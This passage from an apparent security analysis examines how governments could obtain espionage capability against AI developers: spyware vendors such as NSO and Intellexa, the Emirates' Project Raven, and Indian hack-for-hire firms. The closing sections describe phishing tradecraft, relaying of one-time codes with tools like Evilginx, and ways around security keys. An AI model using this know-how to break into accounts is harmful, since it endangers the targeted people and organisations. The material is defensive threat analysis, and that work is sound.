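Export controls in Europe hadn't kept Predator from this customer either. *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a 2023 investigation which found that the French company Nexa Technologies, a member of the Intellexa alliance, had sold Predator to Egypt, Vietnam and Madagascar. Nexa, now called RB 42, says it never designed or sold spyware and had no shareholding links to Intellexa.

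The two best-known cases of commercial spyware aimed at American officials are the attacks in Uganda and on Congress. In Uganda, the attacker avoided a restriction in Pegasus, and the attack worked. Predator, the spyware used against Congress, apparently had no such restriction, but that attack seems to have failed for technical reasons. Neither case gives an AI developer reason to think that a buyer would hesitate to pick American targets.

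### What the vendor can see

A vendor can stop its customers from attacking particular people only if it knows whom they are attacking. NSO says that it does not know, that only its customers operate Pegasus, and that its staff have no access to the intelligence those customers collect.

Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, contradicted this on 2 December 2026. He wrote that NSO "had full access" to what the previous government had gathered by spying on him and others, according to Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*. His claim followed a long investigation. Polish prosecutors have charged nine people and allege that the former government used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022, according to Smalley (2026), in *NSO Group had ‘full access’ to data collected through spyware*. But Tusk was a target himself and is a rival of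 the party he accuses, and he did not explain in his statement how the access worked. NSO did not respond to requests for comment.

Amnesty makes a narrower claim, based on NSO's internal documents. It told Starks that NSO runs the servers that deliver the spyware and relay its data, and that it monitors its customers' systems. A company in that position might well learn which phones a customer attacks, which would be enough to enforce a block, even if it couldn't read the messages on them.

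The evidence about Intellexa is more direct. In December 2025, Inside Story, Haaretz and WAV Research Collective published leaked company material, including a training video from mid-2023. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) examined the material. According to ScheerPost's *Israeli Predator Smartphone Spyware Exposed* (2025), the video begins with an instructor using TeamViewer, an ordinary remote-access program, to connect to a deployed Predator system, and its contents suggest that Intellexa could reach the systems of at least ten customers. CyberScoop quotes an Amnesty technologist as saying that, in at least some cases, company staff could see details of operations and the people targeted.

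Intellexa could probably look at its customers' real operations, though the evidence does not make it likely that it watched them routinely. The remote access could have an innocent explanation. A vendor quoted in TechCrunch's *Sanctioned spyware maker Intellexa had direct access to government espionage victims* said customers grant TeamViewer access to solve technical problems, for as long as necessary and under their own supervision. Amnesty responds that a staff member in the video asks whether the system is a demonstration, and the instructor confirms that it belongs to a live customer.

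Intellexa's access is awkward for the company, because it could have noticed improper targets and refused to serve the customer. The buyer has to trust Intellexa, and possibly its home government, not to tip off the United States. If NSO sees nothing, as it says, its buyers get more secrecy, but the company cannot prevent misuse beyond what its software automatically blocks.

### Ending a contract

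A vendor can cut a customer off once it learns of misuse. In 2021 England's High Court found it more likely than not that agents of Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, had used Pegasus on the phones of his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers during the couple's legal fight over their children. NSO, which makes Pegasus, had learned of the possible misuse in August 2020 and had a warning passed to one of the lawyers. It then ended the contract, and The Guardian reported that it had also stopped its other customers from targeting British numbers.

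Paragon likewise stopped working with its Italian customers in 2025, after the scandal over the targeting of journalists, activists and prominent business people in Italy. In these cases, and after the Uganda hacks, the vendor acted when the victims or the press already knew about the targeting or were about to find out.

Cancelling a customer's service comes too late if they wanted an algorithmic insight and have already copied the messages that contain it. A customer who needs months of access to reach a company's servers has much more to lose from cancellation.

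Losing one vendor also matters less to a customer that has others. Morocco bought surveillance tools from NSO, Hacking Team and the German-British group behind FinFisher, according to an Amnesty report described in allAfrica's *Un lanceur d'alerte révèle que les autorités ont utilisé un réseau*. Morocco has repeatedly denied using spyware on its citizens. A government that lost one of several suppliers would still have to train its officers on another system and might get a worse exploit, but it would not have to start from nothing.

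### US restrictions since 2021

The US government has put the strongest outside pressure on vendors. In November 2021 the Commerce Department added NSO and Candiru to its Entity List, which restricts exports of US technology to the foreign organisations on it. American suppliers need a licence to deal with them, and officials review applications with a "presumption of denial", according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). A listed company can lose its software licences and cloud services, according to SC Media's *US lawmakers ask government to ban 3 hack-for-hire firms* (2026), which covers the lawmakers' request to list three Indian companies.

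The list doesn't bar vendors from selling to other governments, and both companies have continued to operate. Citizen Lab attributed the spyware in the Al Jazeera attacks of 2024 and 2025 to Candiru, and Pegasus infected the Serbian student's phone four years after NSO's listing. The restrictions have probably still hurt the companies. An American private-equity firm paid $130 million for NSO in 2014, while the investors who bought control in 2025 put in only "tens of millions". Lawsuits and bad publicity must also explain part of that fall.

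President Biden's Executive Order 14093 of March 2023 barred federal agencies from buying spyware that endangers national security or enables human rights abuses (Jacobs, *Pegasus creator NSO Group reboots under new ownership, eyes US market*). Vendors that hope for American contracts therefore have a commercial reason to stop their other customers from targeting Americans. In February 2024, the State Department added a policy of restricting visas for people involved in spyware misuse, which it first applied that April (Lawfare, *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*).

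Intellexa got the harshest treatment. The Biden administration put it on the Entity List and in March 2024 imposed financial sanctions, accusing it of involvement in covert surveillance of US officials, journalists and policy experts. Such sanctions freeze assets under American control and generally forbid Americans to do business with the people and companies named. But the leaks and new Predator cases of 2025 led Infosecurity Magazine to describe Intellexa as evading the sanctions.

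US policy has since become more favorable to the vendors, though unevenly. In 2025 the government reactivated ICE's $2 million contract with Paragon for use in drug-trafficking cases. In December 2025 the Trump administration lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa. NSO and Candiru have long tried to get off the Entity List, but NSO was still on it in June 2026 and Candiru in April 2026.

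NSO spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024 in its campaign to leave the Entity List, according to *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). In October 2025, a group led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds agreed to buy control of NSO, which then made David Friedman, Trump's former ambassador to Israel, its chairman. Friedman wants to sell to American police forces and other agencies. Panagiotopoulos points out that the Entity List covers only foreign companies, so a new American corporate structure might make NSO's listing redundant.

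American ownership of an Israeli spyware firm adds US regulation and leaves Israeli regulation in place. CTech's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors* reports that NSO's sale needed approval from Israel's Defense Export Control Agency. heise online's *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group* reports that NSO told TechCrunch its headquarters and core operations would stay in Israel under the defence ministry's supervision. American firms also own Paragon, which has belonged to AE Industrial Partners since late 2024, and Candiru, which Integrity Partners bought in April 2025.

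American ownership of these vendors probably helps an AI developer worried about a foreign government, although critics fear what the vendors might do for American police. Owners who live in the United States have far more to fear from US prosecutors than owners in Tel Aviv do, and a vendor trying to sell to American agencies would ruin its chances by helping someone steal from an American company. This argument assumes that the vendor finds out about the theft or that someone else catches the customer.

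### WhatsApp's lawsuit

A company that catches a spyware vendor can also sue it, as WhatsApp did in October 2019. That May, NSO had used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) describes the legal case that followed. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found that NSO had broken federal and Californian computer-crime laws as well as WhatsApp's terms of service. One ground for the ruling was that NSO's server had sent messages through WhatsApp's California servers 43 times in May 2019. A jury awarded about $168 million in 2025, and Hamilton cut it to just over $4.4 million.

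The permanent injunction of October 2025 threatened NSO more than the final award, which is less than its standard price for a single European licence. The injunction forbids NSO to develop, use or sell technology that interacts with WhatsApp without permission, or to create WhatsApp accounts, and orders it to destroy the code it already has for doing so. NSO told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. Judge Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, according to Mealey's' *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025).

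On 8 June 2026 WhatsApp asked the court to hold NSO in contempt. Its owner, Meta, said it had stopped attempts to trick users into opening malicious links and had removed test accounts and groups that NSO created. Mint's *WhatsApp accuses Israeli spyware NSO Group's Pegasus of targeting users again* reports fewer than ten targets, most of them in Jordan and Lebanon. WhatsApp believes it intervened before any device was infected. It has not named the government responsible.

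On 16 October, Judge Hamilton denied WhatsApp's request to hold NSO in contempt. WhatsApp's evidence came from one Meta investigator, who linked 23 new accounts to NSO through technical and behavioural signs that he did not describe in detail. This fell short of the "clear and convincing evidence" the law requires (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Hamilton found only that WhatsApp hadn't proved a violation, not that NSO had obeyed the order. She also read the order narrowly, as barring NSO from creating accounts but not clearly banning the use of accounts it already had (Dreid, 2026, *NSO Avoids Contempt As WhatsApp Says It's Still Hacking*).

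WhatsApp had withheld the details because it feared that vendors would use them to escape detection. In its written reply, it also argued that NSO deliberately hides its connection to such activity, according to MLex's *WhatsApp files reply in support of contempt order against NSO in US* (2026). Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in September 2024 to protect security information. A lawyer at Access Now told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity" for spyware companies. The judge's position is also strong, because a court can hardly punish a company on evidence that neither of them can check.

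An AI developer that sued a vendor would face the same choice about revealing its detection methods. The WhatsApp ruling would strengthen its legal case, particularly if the attack had passed through the developer's own servers. If the vendor had hacked only an employee's phone through iMessage, the developer might struggle to show that the vendor had broken into anything the developer owned. A lawsuit that takes more than five years to produce an injunction does more to deter vendors than to protect secrets. NSO's chief executive has also confirmed in court that the company looks for ways into phones that don't involve WhatsApp, so an order covering one app leaves other routes open.

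### Prosecutions, the Pall Mall Process and the vendors' defence

A few people in the spyware trade have been prosecuted. In 2026 a Greek court issued what Meta calls the first criminal conviction of spyware company executives, in a case that grew out of the discovery of Predator on phones in Greece. A prison sentence is harder to dismiss than a fine, which a company can treat as a business cost. But the Greek case concerned spying inside Greece, with victims and investigators in the same country. A prosecutor in California would have to get custody of suspects who live abroad.

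International rules are weaker. Since 2024, Britain and France have led the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks meant to agree on responsible use of commercial hacking tools. In 2025 the talks produced a code of practice for states, but it is voluntary and there is no penalty for breaking it. NSO says it takes part and that its safeguards closely match the principles of accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. Panagiotopoulos treats this as part of the lobbying campaign.

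Vendors defend their products by pointing to how governments use them. NSO says it vets the governments it supplies for work against crime and terrorism, and that it has built a compliance system around human rights. Friedman told The Wall Street Journal that the company is far more careful about its licences than it was five or six years ago. Police do need to read dangerous suspects' messages, and a strict vendor is better than a careless one.

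John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab is not persuaded, and after the June filing he accused NSO of treating American courts as "something to bypass" (Citizen Lab, *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting*, 2026). Amnesty objects that nobody independent audits the vendors' assurances. Vetting a client also does not vet the client's targets. NSO shares responsibility for attacks on journalists and politicians if it can see whom its customers target, and if it really can't, its promise rests mainly on blocking phone numbers and on complaints made after an attack.

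Targeting a researcher at an AI company fits none of the vendors' stated purposes. But a customer that wanted her messages would not disclose the reason, and an automatic filter could not distinguish her phone from any other.

### Resellers and states that cannot buy openly

Governments often buy through a middleman. A reseller may have local connections, handle installation or keep the agency's name out of the vendor's contract. The Bulgarian licences record some small deals of this kind. The Emirati signals-intelligence agency bought a Circles system called Vole in 2018 through Securetech, a company in Abu Dhabi, for €9,500. Malaysian military intelligence got the same system through Telekom Malaysia, the country's largest telecoms operator, in a package worth more than €45,000.

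The documents name the agency behind each purchase, so these middlemen did not hide the end user from Bulgaria's licensing office. A reseller can get around the licensing rules by naming a false end user or by passing the equipment on after delivery. Spyware is harder to divert than rifles because it depends on continuing support, and a vendor that can see its customers' systems may notice that the operators are in the wrong country. However, a vendor can avoid finding out by routing the support through the reseller as well.

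Rich governments on good terms with Israel and the United States mostly need money and diplomacy to get a spyware licence, but using the spyware on Americans is harder. They also have more to lose than the licence. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department moved the Emirates into a group of countries generally reserved for close allies and partners, citing among other things the Emirati government's commitments to protect sensitive US technology. Private Emirati companies still need individual approval before they can use the new exceptions for advanced computing equipment, according to National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*. If the Emirates were caught stealing from an American AI developer, they would endanger their supply of the chips needed to use the stolen technology. That risk probably deters an Emirati government more than any clause in a spyware contract.

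Governments such as Vietnam's have weaker ties to the vendors' home states but face no general ban. They have found suppliers in countries with looser rules. These suppliers apparently place fewer restrictions on American targets but have less effective ways of breaking into phones.

North Korea and Iran cannot buy openly from any mainstream vendor. Israeli law treats Iran as an enemy state, and American and European sanctions would make a sale to either government a crime for most companies in the trade. Either government might obtain a system for a while through a false end user, but regular contact with the vendor would probably reveal the real customer eventually. A vendor found supplying North Korea could expect to lose its bank accounts and its licence. A single exploit or a leaked exploit kit works without ongoing contact with a vendor, so the limits in a spyware contract would not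 apply to it.

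## Hiring foreign operators: Project Raven and its successors

A spyware vendor can block its product from targeting American phone numbers. A government that employs its own hackers does not face that restriction, but it depends on people who can refuse an order, resign or talk to the FBI, as some of the former US intelligence personnel in the Emirates' Project Raven eventually did. Raven is unusually well documented because Reuters exposed the programme in January 2019 and three of its managers signed a detailed statement of facts in 2021 as part of a deal with US prosecutors.

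### From CyberPoint to DarkMatter

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, to help run its cyber programmes while it set up its own version of the US National Security Agency, called the National Electronic Security Authority (NESA). CyberPoint assigned more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives to the work, according to the summary of Reuters' findings in *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021).

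CyberPoint needed a State Department licence, and accounts differ on what it allowed. David Evenden, a former NSA operator who joined in 2014, says in Zero Day's *Former NSA Hacker Describes Being Recruited for UAE Spy Program* that it covered only defensive work. Van Grack and Folio report that it also let CyberPoint collect information from communications systems inside and outside the Emirates. Their version seems more likely, because the 2014 licence set rules for sharing material about hacking techniques, which a purely defensive contract would hardly have needed. The licence clearly forbade targeting Americans.

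Evenden was still at the NSA when a headhunter contacted him in June 2014. He moved to Abu Dhabi two months later expecting to defend Emirati networks, but found that his team was doing offensive work for NESA. By the time he left in January 2016, the group had grown to about 35 Americans. He told Zero Day that he had stayed partly because breaking his contract would have meant repaying roughly $30,000.

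At first the team mostly looked for terrorists. In 2015 the requests widened to include the government of Qatar and the movements of its royal family, and some of the Americans began to object. The Emirates then moved the project from CyberPoint to DarkMatter, an Emirati company. Evenden thinks the objections caused the move.

DarkMatter did not have enough hacking skill of its own, so it hired the people who were already doing the job. In October 2015 it offered several CyberPoint employees, including Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, contracts with significant pay rises, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (the charging document). Some analysts went on to earn more than $200,000 a year and some managers close to half a million. Those who accepted stayed in the same building and used the same terminals. CyberPoint's lawyers had warned that Americans would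 need a new licence to do this work for a foreign company, but the three men never applied for one.

Paying 35 people $200,000 each would have cost $7 million a year, about the price of NSO's standard European licence. The team's actual cost is unknown, but a government that can afford Pegasus could probably pay for a similar team.

### Who did what

Emirati officials chose the targets. Baier received their orders, and Adams briefed them on how the operations were going. Cyber Intelligence-Operations, a group of non-Emirati employees, acquired the exploits, built the tools, rented the servers and broke into the devices. Emirati staff worked with them in the same building, and Emirati agencies received the stolen data for further analysis.

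The American managers also had to keep their own people willing. The Emirati government's requests reached the team through Baier and Adams, and Evenden says Adams was good at making them sound like part of the mission. Other former operatives told Reuters that their superiors had promised them the US government approved of the work (Schectman and Bing, 2021, *Ex-U.S. intel operatives admit hacking American networks for UAE*). That promise was presumably more convincing than it would have been from an Emirati official.

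A government that hires people can get services that spyware vendors don't normally offer. According to Evenden, the team regularly bought new laptops, installed malware on them and repackaged them, and the Emiratis gave them to visiting leaders as presents. This needed no zero-day, and at least some of the recipients switched the laptops on.

### Karma

Raven's best-known tool, Karma, broke into iPhones through iMessage without the owner clicking anything. The team bought the main exploits Karma used and built the rest of the tool.

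In May 2016 Baier bought the first exploit from an American company for about $750,000. As delivered, it triggered notifications that the phone's owner could see, copied no data, and might have allowed the victim or Apple to trace the attack to the sender. The team modified the exploit, added an implant, hid the traffic behind anonymisation services and gave operators a graphical console called Karmageddon. A less skilled buyer would have been unable to use the exploit safely.

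Apple updated its software in September 2016, about four months after the purchase, and Karma stopped working on phones that had the update. In October Baier paid a second American company over $1.3 million for a replacement, other tools and maintenance. Karma 2 succeeded in 90% to 95% of attempts until Apple issued another update in August 2017. Both versions still worked on phones without the updates.

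The two purchases cost just over $2 million, well below the price of a Pegasus licence, and no contract limited how many phones the team could attack. The team used Karma in thousands of operations. The engineers' pay reduces the savings, but they could also work on other targets and tools.

### From phones to accounts

Karma automatically copied passwords and session tokens from each phone to the team's servers. The operators then used them to log in to the victims' email, cloud storage and social media accounts, some of them hosted in the United States. Customers who license spyware have to do this step themselves, and it is the most relevant part of Raven for an AI developer. An operator who finds a work login on a researcher's phone can try it the same day, see what it opens and decide what to try next.

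Besides using Karma, the team sent emails with infected attachments and ran password-guessing programs. It also broke into the devices and accounts of employees, associates or relatives to reach the person, company or government they were connected to. The managers' statement shows that Raven attacked companies through their staff, but not that it could take well-guarded files from them, because the statement omits the companies' names and how far the team got inside their networks.

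### The targets

Raven's targets included foreign governments, journalists and human rights activists as well as members of the Islamic State. Schectman and Bing mention a Yemeni Nobel laureate and a BBC television presenter among those hacked with Karma. The team also got into many of Qatar's ministries. Its clients wanted to know whether Qatar had bribed football officials to get the 2022 World Cup.

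The surveillance reached Americans despite the ban on targeting them. While spying on Qatar, Evenden's team intercepted emails between Sheikha Moza bint Nasser and Michelle Obama, then the US first lady. This may have been incidental to spying on the Qatari side of the conversation. Under DarkMatter, the team later spied on three American journalists, whom nobody has publicly identified. Lori Stroud, another former NSA employee, had moved to DarkMatter believing its assurances that she would not have to spy on Americans. She raised questions about the Americans, the company sidelined her, and she later gave information to the FBI.

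Stroud's case is some comfort to an American AI company. Hired Americans may refuse to attack other Americans, and one who refuses can badly damage the programme. However, other Americans stayed for years while the team used stolen logins on servers in the United States. An AI company is also a less sympathetic victim than a journalist, and the operators might see only a list of email addresses.

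### The 2021 agreement

In September 2021 the Justice Department charged Baier, Adams and Gericke with conspiring to break export-control and hacking laws. It agreed to defer the prosecution for three years and then drop the case if the men complied with its terms. The *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* required Baier to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000. Each sum equals the minimum the man admitted gaining from the work after US income tax, so the payments recovered those gains but included no additional fine.

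The restrictions on their careers may have hurt more. The men had to give up their US security clearances and can never seek new ones. They can also never work for Emirati security agencies or for contractors that hack for them. Anyone who breaks this employment ban after the three years must forfeit all pay from the job. During the three years, they needed approval for any job that supported hacking.

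Evenden told Zero Day that this was a terrible precedent, because prosecutors had punished attacks on American computers but left former operatives free to hack foreign ones from abroad. Van Grack and Folio, both former Justice Department lawyers, read the case as a warning. They thought the three men got lenient terms because so many others at CyberPoint and DarkMatter had done similar work, which would have made it hard to prove that these three knew they were breaking the law. A later defendant could not easily claim ignorance after such a well-publicised case.

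Both readings are plausible, but a government recruiting today would probably have to pay an American more than DarkMatter did, or find one who doesn't plan to return to the United States. According to court papers, Baier lives in the Emirates and Gericke, who gave up his US citizenship in 2017, is thought to live in Singapore. Adams lives in the United States.

### Al-Hathloul's lawsuit and the successor firms

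Loujain al-Hathloul, who campaigned for Saudi women's right to drive, sued DarkMatter and the three men in December 2021. She alleges that they used Karma to hack her iPhone, gave her the code name "Purple Sword" and copied her messages during a visit to the United States in late 2017. In March 2018 Emirati police arrested her and sent her to Saudi Arabia, where she says interrogators tortured her and mentioned details of her private communications.

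Courthouse News reports that Judge Karin Immergut dismissed the original suit because her court lacked jurisdiction. Al-Hathloul refiled it with more about the team's American connections. In August 2025, *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Immergut, 2025) let the hacking claims go ahead but dismissed a separate claim that the men had committed a crime against humanity. The judge gave weight to the allegation that the team took data from al-Hathloul's phone while she was in the United States, and to its use of American exploits and anonymisation services.

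At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the hack happened as al-Hathloul describes. Even so, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which helps represent her, says no similar human rights case had got so far under the US hacking law. DarkMatter Group (2025) filed a formal answer to the complaint that October. EFF's *AlHathloul v. DarkMatter* includes the defendants' motion for permission to appeal before a final judgment.

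An AI developer whose systems are in the United States should have less trouble with jurisdiction than the Saudi activist al-Hathloul did. It would still need to find out who had broken in, which al-Hathloul learned from Reuters about two years after the alleged hack.

The programme is harder to follow after 2019. According to the three managers' statement, DarkMatter had successor companies, and the 2021 agreement bars the men from working for any of them, but the public copy omits most of the companies' names. The conduct the men admitted to ended in November 2019, and the case against them reveals little about whether the Emirates has since trained its own people, hired others or done both.

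### What the Emirates bought and what it learned

More than 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (2022), an article based on his book *No Shortcuts*, Smeets argues that making such a force work is much harder and more expensive than it looks. He divides its requirements into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation.

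People matter most in his account. Besides hackers, a force needs linguists, analysts who know the target's country or organisation, and strategists who can say what an operation is for. The Emirates hired the technical staff but could supply much of the rest itself, since its officials already understood Qatari politics. Its own staff would be less useful for stealing from an AI developer, because neither a former NSA operator nor an Emirati intelligence officer is likely to know which technical details matter. The Emirates could borrow someone who does from its own AI companies, an advantage most mid-tier states don't have.

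Exploits are the easiest part to buy and the quickest to stop working, as both versions of Karma showed. Smeets thinks zero-days are overrated. He quotes Rob Joyce, who ran the NSA's hacking unit, as saying that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. The hired operators had that kind of skill, and they took it with them when they left.

The tools were more durable. The team built Karma in the Emirates for an Emirati client, so the code presumably stayed there, and an Emirati officer could probably have learned to use the console. Fitting a new exploit into the system took more expertise. Gericke and other specialists did that work for the second version, and without people like them Karma would have become useless against updated phones no later than August 2017.

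Infrastructure includes the servers and accounts from which a team attacks. Raven's staff created hundreds of accounts under false identities and paid for much of the infrastructure in cryptocurrency, which they mixed with other people's to hide its origin. A government can take over the servers, but they lose their value once a victim identifies them, so the government also has to learn how to replace them.

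Smeets also counts preparation as infrastructure, such as places to test tools and databases of possible targets. The British agency GCHQ, for example, has kept a database of computers used by network engineers and administrators, because these people can reach large amounts of other people's data. In their statement, the managers mention research on targets but describe nothing on that scale. A team that wanted an AI developer's secrets would have to find out who administers the developer's systems, and extra money shortens that work only up to a point.

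Organisation fits these parts together. According to a review from American University, Smeets argues that a good structure integrates resources and knowledge, while a bad one gets in people's way. DarkMatter acquired a working structure almost overnight by hiring the existing managers as a group and leaving them in their old building. It had to replace only the employees who refused to join, more than half a dozen of whom went home.

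There is little evidence that the Emiratis learned to do this themselves. CyberPoint's licence covered training for the Emirati agency, and the two sides had worked together since 2009. Yet in 2015 DarkMatter, the contractor the Emirates had chosen, could not start without the Americans. The agency's own officers may have learned more than the company had. It would be surprising if nobody learned anything from working in the same building as experienced NSA operators for a decade.

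Smeets's framework probably sets too high a standard for Raven, because he writes about military forces, which may have to disrupt an enemy's systems on command. A Lawfare review of the book notes that states are already very well organised for some kinds of espionage. A spy service can wait for an employee to make a mistake, and it needs to succeed only once to steal algorithmic insights.

### Can a rich state simply keep renting?

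Project Raven suggests that a government able to keep buying new contractors, staff and tools might never need skills of its own. The programme lasted about ten years, despite a change of contractor, the loss of some staff and two Apple updates that weakened its main tool. Its managers admitted that its operations became broader and more sophisticated under DarkMatter. The company also recruited people who were neither American nor Emirati, to whom US restrictions on Americans do not apply.

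A government can hire foreign operators only while enough of them are willing to do the work, and Project Raven kept enough of them for long enough to hack phones and email accounts. The arrangement is more likely to break down in a long operation against an American company. Getting from an employee's account into guarded servers can take months, and any hired operator could become a witness in that time. Several former Raven members talked to Reuters, and in early 2016 the FBI began contacting those who had returned home. Employees who feel loyal to the target's country have more reason to talk, so a careful government would keep its American staff off such a job, even though that would exclude some of its best people.

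A government without its own experts also has trouble judging whether the ones it hires are competent or honest. The Emirates dealt with this partly by watching them. Evenden says that the authorities monitored staff who travelled often or had visitors from abroad, and that when he returned to Abu Dhabi without his wife, his managers accused him of collecting intelligence on them. This surveillance can catch a defector, but a minister can't use it to find out that an operation failed because the team was careless.

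On RAND's scale, a team of 35 experienced people is much larger than the ten at OC3 but much smaller than the hundred at OC4. Raven also had a government's money and legal protection at home. It probably ranks between the two levels, and closer to OC4 when working against a neighbour like Qatar than against a well-defended company in California. A few locals who can judge and repeat the work would make such an operation considerably stronger, so the best use of hired foreigners is probably to learn from them.

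North Korea and Iran could hardly copy the Emirati approach, because an American who accepted their money would take a much greater legal risk than Baier did by working for the Emirates, a US partner. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have the money and, like the Emirates, can offer foreigners a comfortable life.

### US law on working for foreign agencies

American law already covered much of what Raven did. A US citizen who helps a foreigner build or use a "defense article" needs a licence from the State Department, even for work done abroad. The seller of the second Karma exploit told Baier that the exploit fell into a lightly controlled export category. The State Department decided in 2019 that both versions of Karma, once assembled, were electronic intelligence systems, and that helping to develop or operate them required a licence. This law is harder to apply to advice that involves no such system.

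The Daily Herald reported in September 2021 that the CIA had warned that foreign governments were increasingly hiring former US intelligence operatives. That month the House intelligence committee backed a bill that would keep former intelligence employees out of certain jobs for 30 months. Such a ban might have stopped Evenden, who went to Abu Dhabi within days of finishing his military service at the NSA. It would not have covered Gericke, a military veteran who had never worked in the intelligence community.

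The Commerce Department has separate powers over Americans who support foreign agencies. Congress gave it authority over help for military intelligence in 2018 and extended this to civilian intelligence and security agencies in 2022. The department issued rules under the 2018 law in January 2021. It proposed rules under the 2022 law in 2024 but has not finalized them. The administration had planned to issue an interim final rule in July 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers press Commerce to restrict Americans from aiding foreign spy agencies*, but had published nothing by late August.

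On 25 August 2026, six members of Congress from both parties asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to further restrict what Americans can sell to foreign intelligence agencies. They wrote that agencies in many countries can still legally hire American consultants and buy American cyber and AI technology for use against Americans (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026). They also asked for tighter rules on private surveillance firms, which would have to swear that they serve no intelligence or security agency outside a list of trusted countries before American suppliers could deal with them. This would affect firms like DarkMatter, a private company working for Emirati intelligence.

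The 2024 proposal would require a licence for certain kinds of support to military or civilian intelligence agencies in 45 countries, including China and Russia. The department would normally refuse applications involving China and would reject those involving Russia under existing policy. Its treatment of the Emirates is less certain because it eased export controls on the country in July 2026, which makes strict controls on Emirati agencies less likely.

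The letter proposes reversing the approach, so that Americans would need a licence to work for any foreign intelligence or security agency outside the trusted countries. To qualify as trusted, a country would need a strong human rights record and could not spy on the United States. The Emirates would struggle to meet either condition after Raven, and Saudi Arabia would probably fail the first.

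## Hack-for-hire firms in India and their clients

American licensing rules apply to Americans, so they don't cover a company in Delhi whose own staff break into email accounts for a fee. Indian firms have sold this service for more than fifteen years. It is the cheapest of the four purchases and requires the least from the buyer, who needs no hackers, exploits or export licence.

### From a name to a mailbox

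Appin, the Delhi company that turned such break-ins into an organised business, took orders through a website once called My Commando. Clients logged in and named the email account, computer or phone they wanted hacked. They could follow the hackers' progress and later received instructions for downloading the stolen data. Reuters' *How An Indian Startup Hacked The World* (2023) is based partly on more than a year of the site's logs.

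The hackers begin by studying the target. Tej Singh Rathore, a hacker who spoke to undercover reporters for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Inside the global hack-for-hire industry*, said he spent between a week and a month on this. He used software to collect details about a person's family, upbringing and holidays, and watched WhatsApp to learn when they were usually online. He then wrote a message based on what he had learned. He wrote to the owner of a small London brewery as an Italian businessman who wanted a 40% stake in it. Appin's clients could choose fake job offers as the lure, which would suit an AI researcher who already hears from recruiters.

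The message contains a link to a false login page. Citizen Lab's *Dark Basin*, a study of one such operation, found copies of the login pages for Google, Yahoo, Facebook and services that particular targets or their employers used. When a victim typed in a password, the page recorded it and emailed it to the hackers, who logged in to the real account through a commercial VPN.

Google's *Countering hack-for-hire groups* describes how a Russian group and one based in the Emirates kept access to victims' email by authorising an ordinary mail program, such as Thunderbird, to read the messages. That permission lasts until the victim changes the password. Rathore offered to give clients the login details, upload the messages to a shared database, or film himself opening every email and attachment.

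None of this needs a zero-day, because the victim hands over the password and the attacker logs in normally. Prompt updates and Lockdown Mode, which make phone spyware harder to use, therefore offer little protection.

The hackers make up for modest technical skill by trying many times. Citizen Lab found that some valuable targets received more than a hundred attempts, which varied widely in content. Fahmi Quadir, who runs a New York investment firm, first got horoscopes, then pornography, and eventually messages that imitated her colleagues and sister. She believes the attacks failed. But someone who recognises 98% of false messages would have an 87% chance of falling for at least one in a hundred, if each attempt were independent. In practice the chance may be lower, because a clumsy early message can put the target on guard.

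Labour is cheap enough to make hacking for hire worthwhile. Reuters' *How mercenary hackers sway litigation battles* (2022) reports that BellTroX, a firm founded by a former Appin employee, paid some workers as little as 25,000 rupees a month, then about $370. Its owner charged from a few thousand dollars per account to $20,000 for a priority target. Rathore quoted almost the same range. These prices are several years old, but one place in a standard European Pegasus licence cost about $470,000, enough to have more than twenty mailboxes hacked at BellTroX's top rate. A German private investigator told Reuters that Appin got him a target's communications in three days for about $3,000.

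### One-time codes, security keys and passkeys

Many accounts require a one-time code as well as a password, which stops a thief who has only the password. But a fake login page can collect the code too and pass it to the real site within seconds. The real site issues a session token, which the attacker keeps. According to Google, many hack-for-hire groups use free phishing tools such as Evilginx, which automates this relay. Logins approved by tapping a phone prompt have much the same weakness.

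Hardware security keys and passkeys close this gap. A security key is a small device that the user plugs into a computer or holds against a phone, while a passkey is the same kind of credential stored on the phone or computer itself. When a user registers one with a website, the device creates a pair of cryptographic keys for that site's address, keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. At each login the site sends a random challenge, which the browser passes to the device along with the address of the page requesting the login. The device signs only with a key it made for that address, so a false page gets nothing useful even if it fools the victim.

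An attacker can get around this protection if the account also accepts a texted code or if a help desk will reset it over the phone. The attacker might also trick a user into authorising a malicious app, and an implant on a laptop can copy the session token after a genuine login. Google recommends its Advanced Protection setting, which requires a passkey or security key, to people at high risk.

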